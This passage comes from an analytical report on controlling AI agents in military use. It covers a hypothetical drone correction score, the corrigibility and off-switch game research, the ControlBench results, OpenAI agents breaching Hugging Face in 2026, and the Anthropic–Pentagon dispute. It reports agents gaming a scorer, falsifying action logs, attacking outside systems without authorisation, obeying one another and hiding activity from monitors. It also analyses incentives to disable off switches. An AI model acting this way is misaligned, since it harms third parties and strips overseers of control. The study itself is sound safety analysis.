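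The control system also sends probes, which are small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders. A probe might tell a drone to turn a secondary sensor by a few degrees. An agent that starts to ignore these orders may later resist an important one.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the score with made-up readings from an invented mission and reports no tests on real or simulated drones. The example can therefore show how the score is supposed to work, but not whether it would.

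Eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones treat the target as real. The commander orders more frequent checkpoints and sends the three a probe. At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the area.

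At minute 33, the commander resets part of the third drone's beliefs. The drone's confidence in the disputed assessments returns to neutral, and it rebuilds those assessments from sources the operator has verified. An audit then flags the corrupted feed for every drone. A scheduled checkpoint at minute 45 shows no further problems.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget left | Checkpoint | Group | Score |
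|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

The drones spend about five minutes limited to reversible actions and return to normal operations 22 minutes after the deception began. Because the score fell below 0.6, Sahoo's rules require a review afterwards to establish the cause and decide who was accountable.

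### Errors in the arithmetic

The correction figures do not all use the same scale. The third drone made 40 per cent of the intended change, but the table lists this as 0.67, which means Sahoo divided 0.4 by a target of 0.6. The raw values of 0.92 and 0.88 at minutes 0 and 33 appear unchanged, as if the target were 1.0. Using a target of 1.0 throughout would lower the score at minute 28 from 0.58 to 0.40, the bottom of the band for reversible actions. Any lower score would require the commander to authorise every action.

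The 0.6 target probably comes from Sahoo's certification rule, which requires an agent to carry out at least 60 per cent of a moderate correction and 90 per cent of a large one, such as an order to abort. Using the 60 per cent pass mark as the target gives a full score to a drone that ignores 40 per cent of an order. It can also leave the commander unwarned, because the dashboard sends an alert only when the correction figure drops below 0.6. A drone that scored 0.67 would trigger no alert, even though it had disregarded most of an order.

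The final score, 0.86 at minute 45, is too high unless commanders replenished the drones' irreversibility budgets, which Sahoo allows but the scenario doesn't mention. The budget counts everything an agent has used since the mission began, so the share remaining can't rise unless the budget does. That share was 0.71 at minute 33, and a score of 0.86 requires all six figures to be at least 0.86. A drone with Sahoo's individual budget of 5.0 would have used 1.45 by minute 33, and its budget would have to grow to about 10.4 for 86 per cent to remain. Without a new grant, the score could not have risen above 0.71, and the drones would have stayed under closer monitoring.

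The budget also fits badly with the rest of the scheme. Once an agent has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, the budget figure falls below 0.6, and so does the score. The agent may then take only reversible actions, and the rules freeze its budget. If a drone has a budget of 5.0 and no action uses more than 1, it can never use more than 3.0, so the dashboard's budget alert, set at 0.3, would never go off.

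Two smaller errors don't affect the score. The group figure stays at 1.0 at minute 28, but it should be 0.88 because one drone in eight was not following its orders. Sahoo also writes that the score captured the compound effect of two simultaneous failures, but the score is a minimum and would have been 0.58 even if the third drone had obeyed the correction perfectly.

Sahoo could fix all of these mistakes with a few changes to the formulas. The mistakes matter because the score is meant to restrict real drones automatically, and changing one unstated divisor moves the score by 0.18, nearly the width of a response band.

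### When the commander is wrong too

A harder problem to fix is that agreement improves the belief measurement even when the shared belief is false. Suppose the false data at minute 23 had fooled the commander as well as the drones. The belief gap would have closed, the lowest remaining figure would have been 0.85, and the score would have indicated normal operations. Automation bias would therefore raise the score. Conversely, if the drones had found a real target that the commander refused to believe was there, the score would have fallen, and a reset would have erased correct information.

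The correction measurement also has a flaw, because Sahoo defines the change in behaviour as a distance, which ignores direction. Read literally, this definition gives a full score to a drone that is ordered to turn 30 degrees left and turns 30 degrees right. The interpretation measurement requires a way to compute how far apart two meanings are, which Sahoo leaves for later work. It also requires somebody to record what each order was meant to achieve, during a mission in which the commander is already monitoring six readings.

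An enemy could attack the score, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". This resembles jamming a drone that halts when it loses contact. The enemy might fake evidence that a good sensor has been corrupted, so that the commander orders a reset and blinds the drones. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That might help, but commanders would also find it harder to predict when the drones will stop doing something useful.

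The individual measurements may be more useful than the combined score. Testers at a range could give an agent a hundred corrections and measure how much its behaviour changed after each, without deciding how to weigh the results against a belief gap. Sahoo accepts that all six measurements still need calibration against real agents, and that the workload for operators needs study.

### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

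Sahoo's third drone resists because it has too much false evidence. Alignment researchers have worried for longer about a machine that resists because it would lose something by obeying. A widely repeated story seemed to show this happening in a US Air Force test.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the air force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, described a simulated drone that had orders to destroy missile sites but needed a person's final approval. Training had taught it that destroying the sites was preferred, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. According to Worldcrunch, the drone in Hamilton's account also cut the communications system. People had good reason to believe the test was real, since DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*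 quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation".

No such test took place. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that the air force denied it. The society corrected its summary the next day. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he still called the outcome plausible.

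The story fairly illustrates an argument that researchers had set out formally eight years earlier, but because it is a thought experiment, it is not evidence of how any drone behaves. Real incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, are a much better source for that.

### Conditions for accepting correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a capable system with no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

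- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

Sahoo's third drone fails the first condition and arguably the second, because its acknowledgement suggested that it had obeyed.

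A system built to maximise a score will usually score more if it keeps running. Suppose the drone in Hamilton's story expects 10 points if it completes its mission, and its designers award points for shutting down when someone presses the stop button. If they award 4, the drone loses 6 points from being stopped, so it has an incentive to keep the operator away from the button. If they award 15, it gains 5 points from being stopped, and might aim at a friendly base to make the operator press the button. Only an award of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

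That balance is hard to keep because the expected value of the mission keeps changing. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapt from work by Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the award so that being stopped is always worth as much to the agent as carrying on. The agent then shuts down on command and has no incentive to prevent or cause the command.

But Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will also give up nothing to keep its off switch working. If it writes the control software for a group of smaller drones, and adding a stop function takes one extra second, it will leave the function out. The agent gets full compensation when someone presses the button, whether or not the smaller drones stop, so it has no reason to spend the extra second.

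The agent may also arrange to be switched off whenever it has bad luck. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses its stop button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent values every case as though the button had not been pressed, so it now expects the full 10 points. A drone with the same flaw might provoke its operator into stopping it whenever a mission went badly.

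The paper offers no solution that meets all its conditions, and most later proposals meet them only in part. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, states the problem more briefly as building an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. "Shuts down" has to be defined carefully because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent operating heavy machinery could endanger people nearby by releasing the controls at once. A drone could also endanger people if a monitor cut its power over a town.

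Sahoo's framework leaves the agent's incentive to resist in place and puts restraints around the agent. Soares and colleagues advise against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable enough system may find a gap in the restraints. They are probably right about very capable systems. But nobody has a proven way to remove the incentive from the agents that armies could field soon, so outside restraints are worth having. An agent with a reason to resist also has a reason to make its readings look good, which is why Sahoo insists that the agent must be unable to tell a probe from a real order.

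### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give a machine a reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

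Suppose a drone has found what may be an enemy missile launcher. A strike is worth +10 if the commander would want it, which has a probability of 0.6, and −12 if the commander would not, which has a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

If the drone waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the good strikes go ahead and the bad ones don't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The drone does better by deferring because the person's decision gives it new information.

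People do make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right, some good strikes are lost and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring is then worth

6 × (1 − e) − 4.8 × e = 6 − 10.8e.

This is more than 1.2 only while e is below about 0.44. The limit falls quickly as the drone becomes more confident.

| Drone's confidence that the strike is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
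|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 − 10.8e | 44% of the time |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8 − 10.4e | 23% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 − 10.1e | 6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never better |

A drone that is certain has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance that the person is wrong gives it a reason to bypass them. Two later papers examine the same relationship. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as the first row of the table shows for a person who errs half the time.

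Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also hold that a machine sometimes should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

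In their model, the person is the robot's only source of information. If there are other sources, the robot may do better to disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself. A military drone has cameras, radio receivers and data from other drones, so the assumption fails in the setting most relevant here.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. A machine may be unsure what its goal is and still be sure how to find out. They imagine a machine whose designers have told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a drone that learns its commander's wishes from past orders might treat a sudden change of policy as a mistake by the commander.

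### Tired operators and forged commands

In the off-switch game, a drone has less reason to wait for a tired operator. When the drone is 60 per cent confident, waiting for a rested operator who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 4.9, while waiting for an exhausted one who errs 50 per cent of the time is worth 0.6, half the value of acting without waiting. If the drone's figures are right, it does better to act alone when the operator is exhausted. Even then, an army would not want it to, because the figures come from the machine that the operator is there to check, and a person is still legally answerable for the strike.

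The kind of mistake matters too. If r is the share of good strikes that the operator refuses and a is the share of bad ones that the operator approves, then

value of deferring = 6 × (1 − r) − 4.8 × a.

If the operator approves everything, this value is 1.2, the same as the value of acting, so the drone gains nothing by bypassing the operator. If the operator refuses everything, the value is zero. The incentive to escape control is therefore strongest when the operator is cautious and disappears when the operator is careless. So a drone that always waits for approval may have an operator who never refuses, and careless operators are the greater danger to people on the ground.

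Operators can make both mistakes at once. If they reviewed strikes as badly as the inexperienced radiologists reviewed mammograms, r would be about 0.2 and a about 0.8. Deferring would then be worth 0.96, slightly less than acting.

Forged commands reduce the value of deferring to the operator in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's decision to switch a robot off with a bolt of lightning, which may also switch it off but carries no information about whether its plan was good. An enemy's stop command is no more useful than the lightning. Suppose the real operator never errs, but an enemy controls the channel with probability f. If the enemy can only stop strikes, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − f), which is better than acting without approval as long as f is below 0.8. If the enemy can also forge approvals, and always gives the worst answer, deferring is worth 6 − 10.8f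 and is better only when f is below about 0.44. Secret keys and a separate channel that can only stop the drone therefore protect it from the enemy and also strengthen its reason to defer.

It would still be unwise to let the drone estimate f itself. The third drone at the river crossing had strong evidence of a target and an order to ignore it, and a capable planner could explain the contradiction by deciding that the order was forged. Instead, a separate component could check the key and enforce any order that passes. Sahoo similarly requires the agent to defer to an explicit override unless the override breaks a fixed safety rule, and has more senior people watch for operators who have made a mistake or been compromised by the enemy.

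The game has only one human player, and adding a second is left for later work. In an armed force, the operator, the commander and the legal adviser may disagree about a strike, and the chain of command determines whose answer counts.

### Controllability apart from alignment

In *Position* (May 2026), Li, Feng and Sun, three researchers in Singapore and China, argue that alignment and controllability are separate properties and need separate tests. They define a controllable system as one that reliably yields to explicit commands to stop, change course or accept limits while it is running, and works normally without such commands. This definition concerns how the machine responds, whereas controllability usually means an ability that authorised people have. The paper sets out five requirements, and Sahoo's scenario shows what each would involve.

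| Requirement | Meaning | The drones at the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Commands of higher priority override the task | One drone fails, because it keeps watching the false target |
| Interruptibility | A stop takes effect in time, with no way round it | Unknown, because nobody orders a full stop |
| Runtime enforceability | Something binds the system during use, beyond what it learned in training | Partly met, through the limit to reversible actions |
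| Persistence | A command stays in force over many steps | Unclear until the reset, after which the corrupted feed stays flagged |
| Auditability | Records let people reconstruct what happened | Met, because the review can trace the false data |

To show that present safeguards fall short, the researchers built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks. Each task gives an agent a risky objective and a restriction, such as a stop signal or a limit on its permissions. The tasks cover six kinds of computer misuse, including tampering with software updates and keeping unauthorised access to a system. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each agent worked in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and could read files, run commands and use the web.

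The researchers counted a failure when an agent made real progress towards the forbidden objective despite the restriction. The plain agent failed on 63 per cent of tasks. Adding publicly available safety modules reduced this to 58 per cent, and using a system that chose modules automatically reduced it to 59 per cent. On tasks that involved scouting internal systems, all three versions failed at least 90 per cent of the time.

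Li and colleagues report that agents often failed by acknowledging a restriction, adding cautious language and continuing towards the same goal by another route. This looks much like the failure Sahoo calls correction absorption, so that failure is more than a theoretical possibility, although these were software agents that were not flying aircraft.

The results are weaker evidence about stopping an agent than they first appear. The researchers wrote many of the tasks using methods for tricking models into misbehaving, and they put the restriction in the task description. An agent that fails may have agreed to a harmful request, which is a failure of alignment. To distinguish this from a failure to obey a stop signal, the researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without the signal, but their main results contain no such comparison. They also did not test stopping an agent from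 outside. Anyone with access to the containers could presumably have ended a run by shutting one down, whatever the agent was doing.

The small benefit from the safety modules is also uncertain. The plain agent had up to 900 seconds per session and eight retries, while the versions with modules had 600 seconds and five retries. The versions with modules therefore had less time to act harmfully, which may explain some of the five-point improvement.

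Li and colleagues answer three objections to their position. The first is that better alignment will solve the problem, and they reply that people need a way to intervene when a system's usual good behaviour fails. The second is that filters and monitors are enough, and they reply that an agent blocked from one action can comply and look for another path. The third is that control has drawbacks, including needless interruptions and disputes over who may override the system. They concede this but think the drawbacks are acceptable where failures can't be undone. They have sketched their own design for a controllable system but have not built or tested it.

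The distinction is useful to armed forces because a commander may need to stop a drone that is doing exactly what it was asked to do. For example, a ceasefire can begin while an agent is pursuing a lawful objective. The agent's aims were right until then, but the commander now needs it to accept the change.

### Alignment as a test of military readiness

Some people inside the US defence establishment want to test for alignment as well. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the air force and the National Intelligence University, object to the Pentagon's long-standing scale for judging whether a technology is ready. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. An AI system could reach level 7 with a successful prototype and still fail in conditions missing from its training data.

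The proposal, which is not Pentagon policy, adds five criteria: alignment, justified confidence based on testing, governance, data quality and the readiness of the system's users. Alignment comes first and is defined as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. Civilian companies usually assess whether a model does what its designers or users intend, while the military definition refers to commanders' intentions. Under this definition, a loitering munition would have to comply with no-strike zones and ceasefires, and never search for targets outside its authorisation.

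Testers would look for scenarios in which the system breaks these limits, and pass it if extensive testing found none. Browne and Bailey admit that deciding what is "aligned" enough is partly a value judgement, that complete assurance is arguably impossible, and that tight constraints may make a system less effective. They still think a low alignment score should stop deployment until engineers correct the problem, but they would sometimes allow an urgently needed system into use when it only partly meets one criterion.

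This test might not catch the problem with the third drone at the river crossing. The drone's mission was to watch the crossing, and it kept watching what looked like an important target there, so a tester who checked only its goals might pass it. Browne and Bailey put the "kill switch" under governance and people's readiness to use it under human readiness, so a tester would have to look under three separate headings to learn whether the drone was fit to fly.

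## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI, and the company had meant to keep them cut off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

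Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

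### Why the agents attacked

Each task in the test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI later identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

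OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they inferred from the published paper on the test that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method at all, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flag.

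OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's figures are consistent with both explanations. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 joined mainly to learn about the scorer and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' work. An AI model classified these motives, and METR had no time to check the results carefully. In either case, the agents were trying to pass a test, and before joining the attack, many wrote that it was outside their task.

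The 700 attackers were 58 per cent of the agents on the board, but agents joined more readily than that figure suggests. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with more safeguards.

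### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that stopping the run is not required |
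| 4–7 July | Agents' activity causes an outage | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, repair it and restart the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI does not recognise the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests |
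| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and starts containing them |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". People at the company had seen the message board, but the leaders in charge of the early July response did not grasp its importance. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume.

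Hugging Face knew that AI agents were attacking it but not whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could not identify the model that had powered the attack.

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting the same incident afterwards is an easy test.

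The records may also become less reliable. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents it studied had falsified some entries in the record of their actions, in small and obvious trials meant to prepare for deceiving the scorer. It found little reasoning about deceiving people. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. A later model might not make that assumption.

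No agent in METR's records alerted a person. A search found only three to six that considered it, and one of them dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken. If a few hundred agents had reported impossible tasks on 8 July, staff would have had a reason to investigate.

### Whether OpenAI could stop them

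OpenAI could stop the agents once it tried, but only in stages. It first ended the ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test across the company. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI is still building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

Meanwhile, the agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Such access might let an agent interfere with the equipment used to stop it. However, the case provides little evidence about corrigibility, because nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack on Hugging Face.

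Much of the attack ended around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large group of agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR could not establish why they stopped, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI's own alert came six days later.

### Who had the authority

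On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew enough to consider stopping the run, but they advised against it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit would probably have been short enough in July, when about eleven hours passed between the agents' first successful intrusion into a Hugging Face server and their first ability to run their own commands there.

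OpenAI also wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would fit the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which allows a machine to stop the system. In the same post, OpenAI writes that companies must keep their systems under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the weapons debate, and OpenAI doesn't say how much control is enough.

The agents took orders from one another, using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "GO" to coordinate their work. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Secret keys protect a drone's commands only because an army decides who receives the keys. The agents' signatures could show which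 agent had sent an order, but no agent on the board had any right to authorise an attack.

Hugging Face faced a different problem of authority when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The suppliers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the staff. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

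### The pauses and the incidents that followed

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

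In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again, for eleven days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because the July attack was not trivial either.

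In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside researchers at METR and Redwood said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

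Replacing one company's research model would not remove the problem, because other laboratories have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their models.

### Pausing in a laboratory and in combat

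From what OpenAI has disclosed, its pauses covered training and internal use of its most capable models. The company lost money and time, but nobody depended on those models for protection. A ship's crew whose defensive gun malfunctions during a missile attack cannot switch it off for eleven days, and a Patriot crew with a minute to decide could not use OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

The US Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot fire resembled a pause, but it might have led to deaths if Iraq had had more missiles left. A force that expects to withdraw an AI system in wartime therefore needs to have a substitute ready, such as a manual mode that crews still practise.

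This contrast is exaggerated, though, because it compares a laboratory's research with an army's last line of defence. An army can suspend trials of a prototype drone about as easily as OpenAI can suspend training. It could also stop using software that proposes targets for planned strikes and have analysts do the work more slowly. A laboratory will also find it harder to pause once other people depend on its models for protection. If a supplier had withdrawn the model that Hugging Face was using to analyse the break-in, it would have slowed the defenders but not the attackers.

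### Inquiries and responsibility

Armed forces have long-established procedures for investigating accidents. The inquiries into the Stark, the Yugiri and the British Tornado all established who had known what, and investigators use the principle of command responsibility to determine whose decisions to examine. Under that principle, an investigation of OpenAI would focus on whoever was in charge of the tests on 27 June and what that person should have known. In its report, OpenAI instead attributes the advice to "on-call response staff" and promises to define who decides next time.

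METR's investigators could not compel OpenAI to cooperate. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded its safeguards and its response to the attack, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. METR wants investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the proposed remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this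 could take weeks or months.

Military institutions are a weaker model for acting on warnings. The US Army took Patriot into Iraq with a fault that testers had already found. Armed forces also investigate themselves and often publish only a summary. By contrast, OpenAI and METR published reports of 37 and 91 pages less than seven weeks after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

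In a dispute between governments, a delay like OpenAI's in recognising its own agents could be more dangerous than the break-in itself. If a military laboratory's agents had attacked a foreign company, their government might have sincerely denied it for nine days. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up would not help while neither side knew whose agents were responsible.

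## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who controls a model

OpenAI could pause its models after the Hugging Face attack because it was running them. When an armed force runs a company's model, the company may also claim a say in how the model is used. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over that claim for most of 2026. In June, while two lawsuits were under way, the president issued a memorandum supporting the government's position.

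### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work whose usage policy was looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

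The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy for the Department of War ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One read this to mean that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one for machines. That matters most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's directive on them is a policy, not a law. A contract for "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon put a model into a weapon even if the directive no longer required a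 senior review.

Anthropic had different reasons for each exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he said the law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. For example, an analyst at an agency that may lawfully buy location data and read public posts might need a week to combine them into a picture of one person's life. A model could do the same for a whole city, and the agency would need no new legal power. Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

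### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national security. The government normally keeps the supply-chain risk label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

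Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

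The formal papers followed on 3 March. Michael had written a four-page supporting memorandum in which he argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also claimed that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had turned hostile in the press. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

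Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that email hard to reconcile with the memorandum. She also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The threats are more compatible than she allowed, because a navy that depends on a single fuel supplier has reason to fear that supplier's conditions. That dependence is a reason to find a second supplier or negotiate harder, but it doesn't make the first supplier a saboteur.

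Michael later explained what he meant by an approval role. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. If his account is right, this was the weakest part of Anthropic's position, because an officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. But the offer was for exceptions to prohibited uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

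### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night the deadline passed. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety software and agreed to supply its models only through the cloud.

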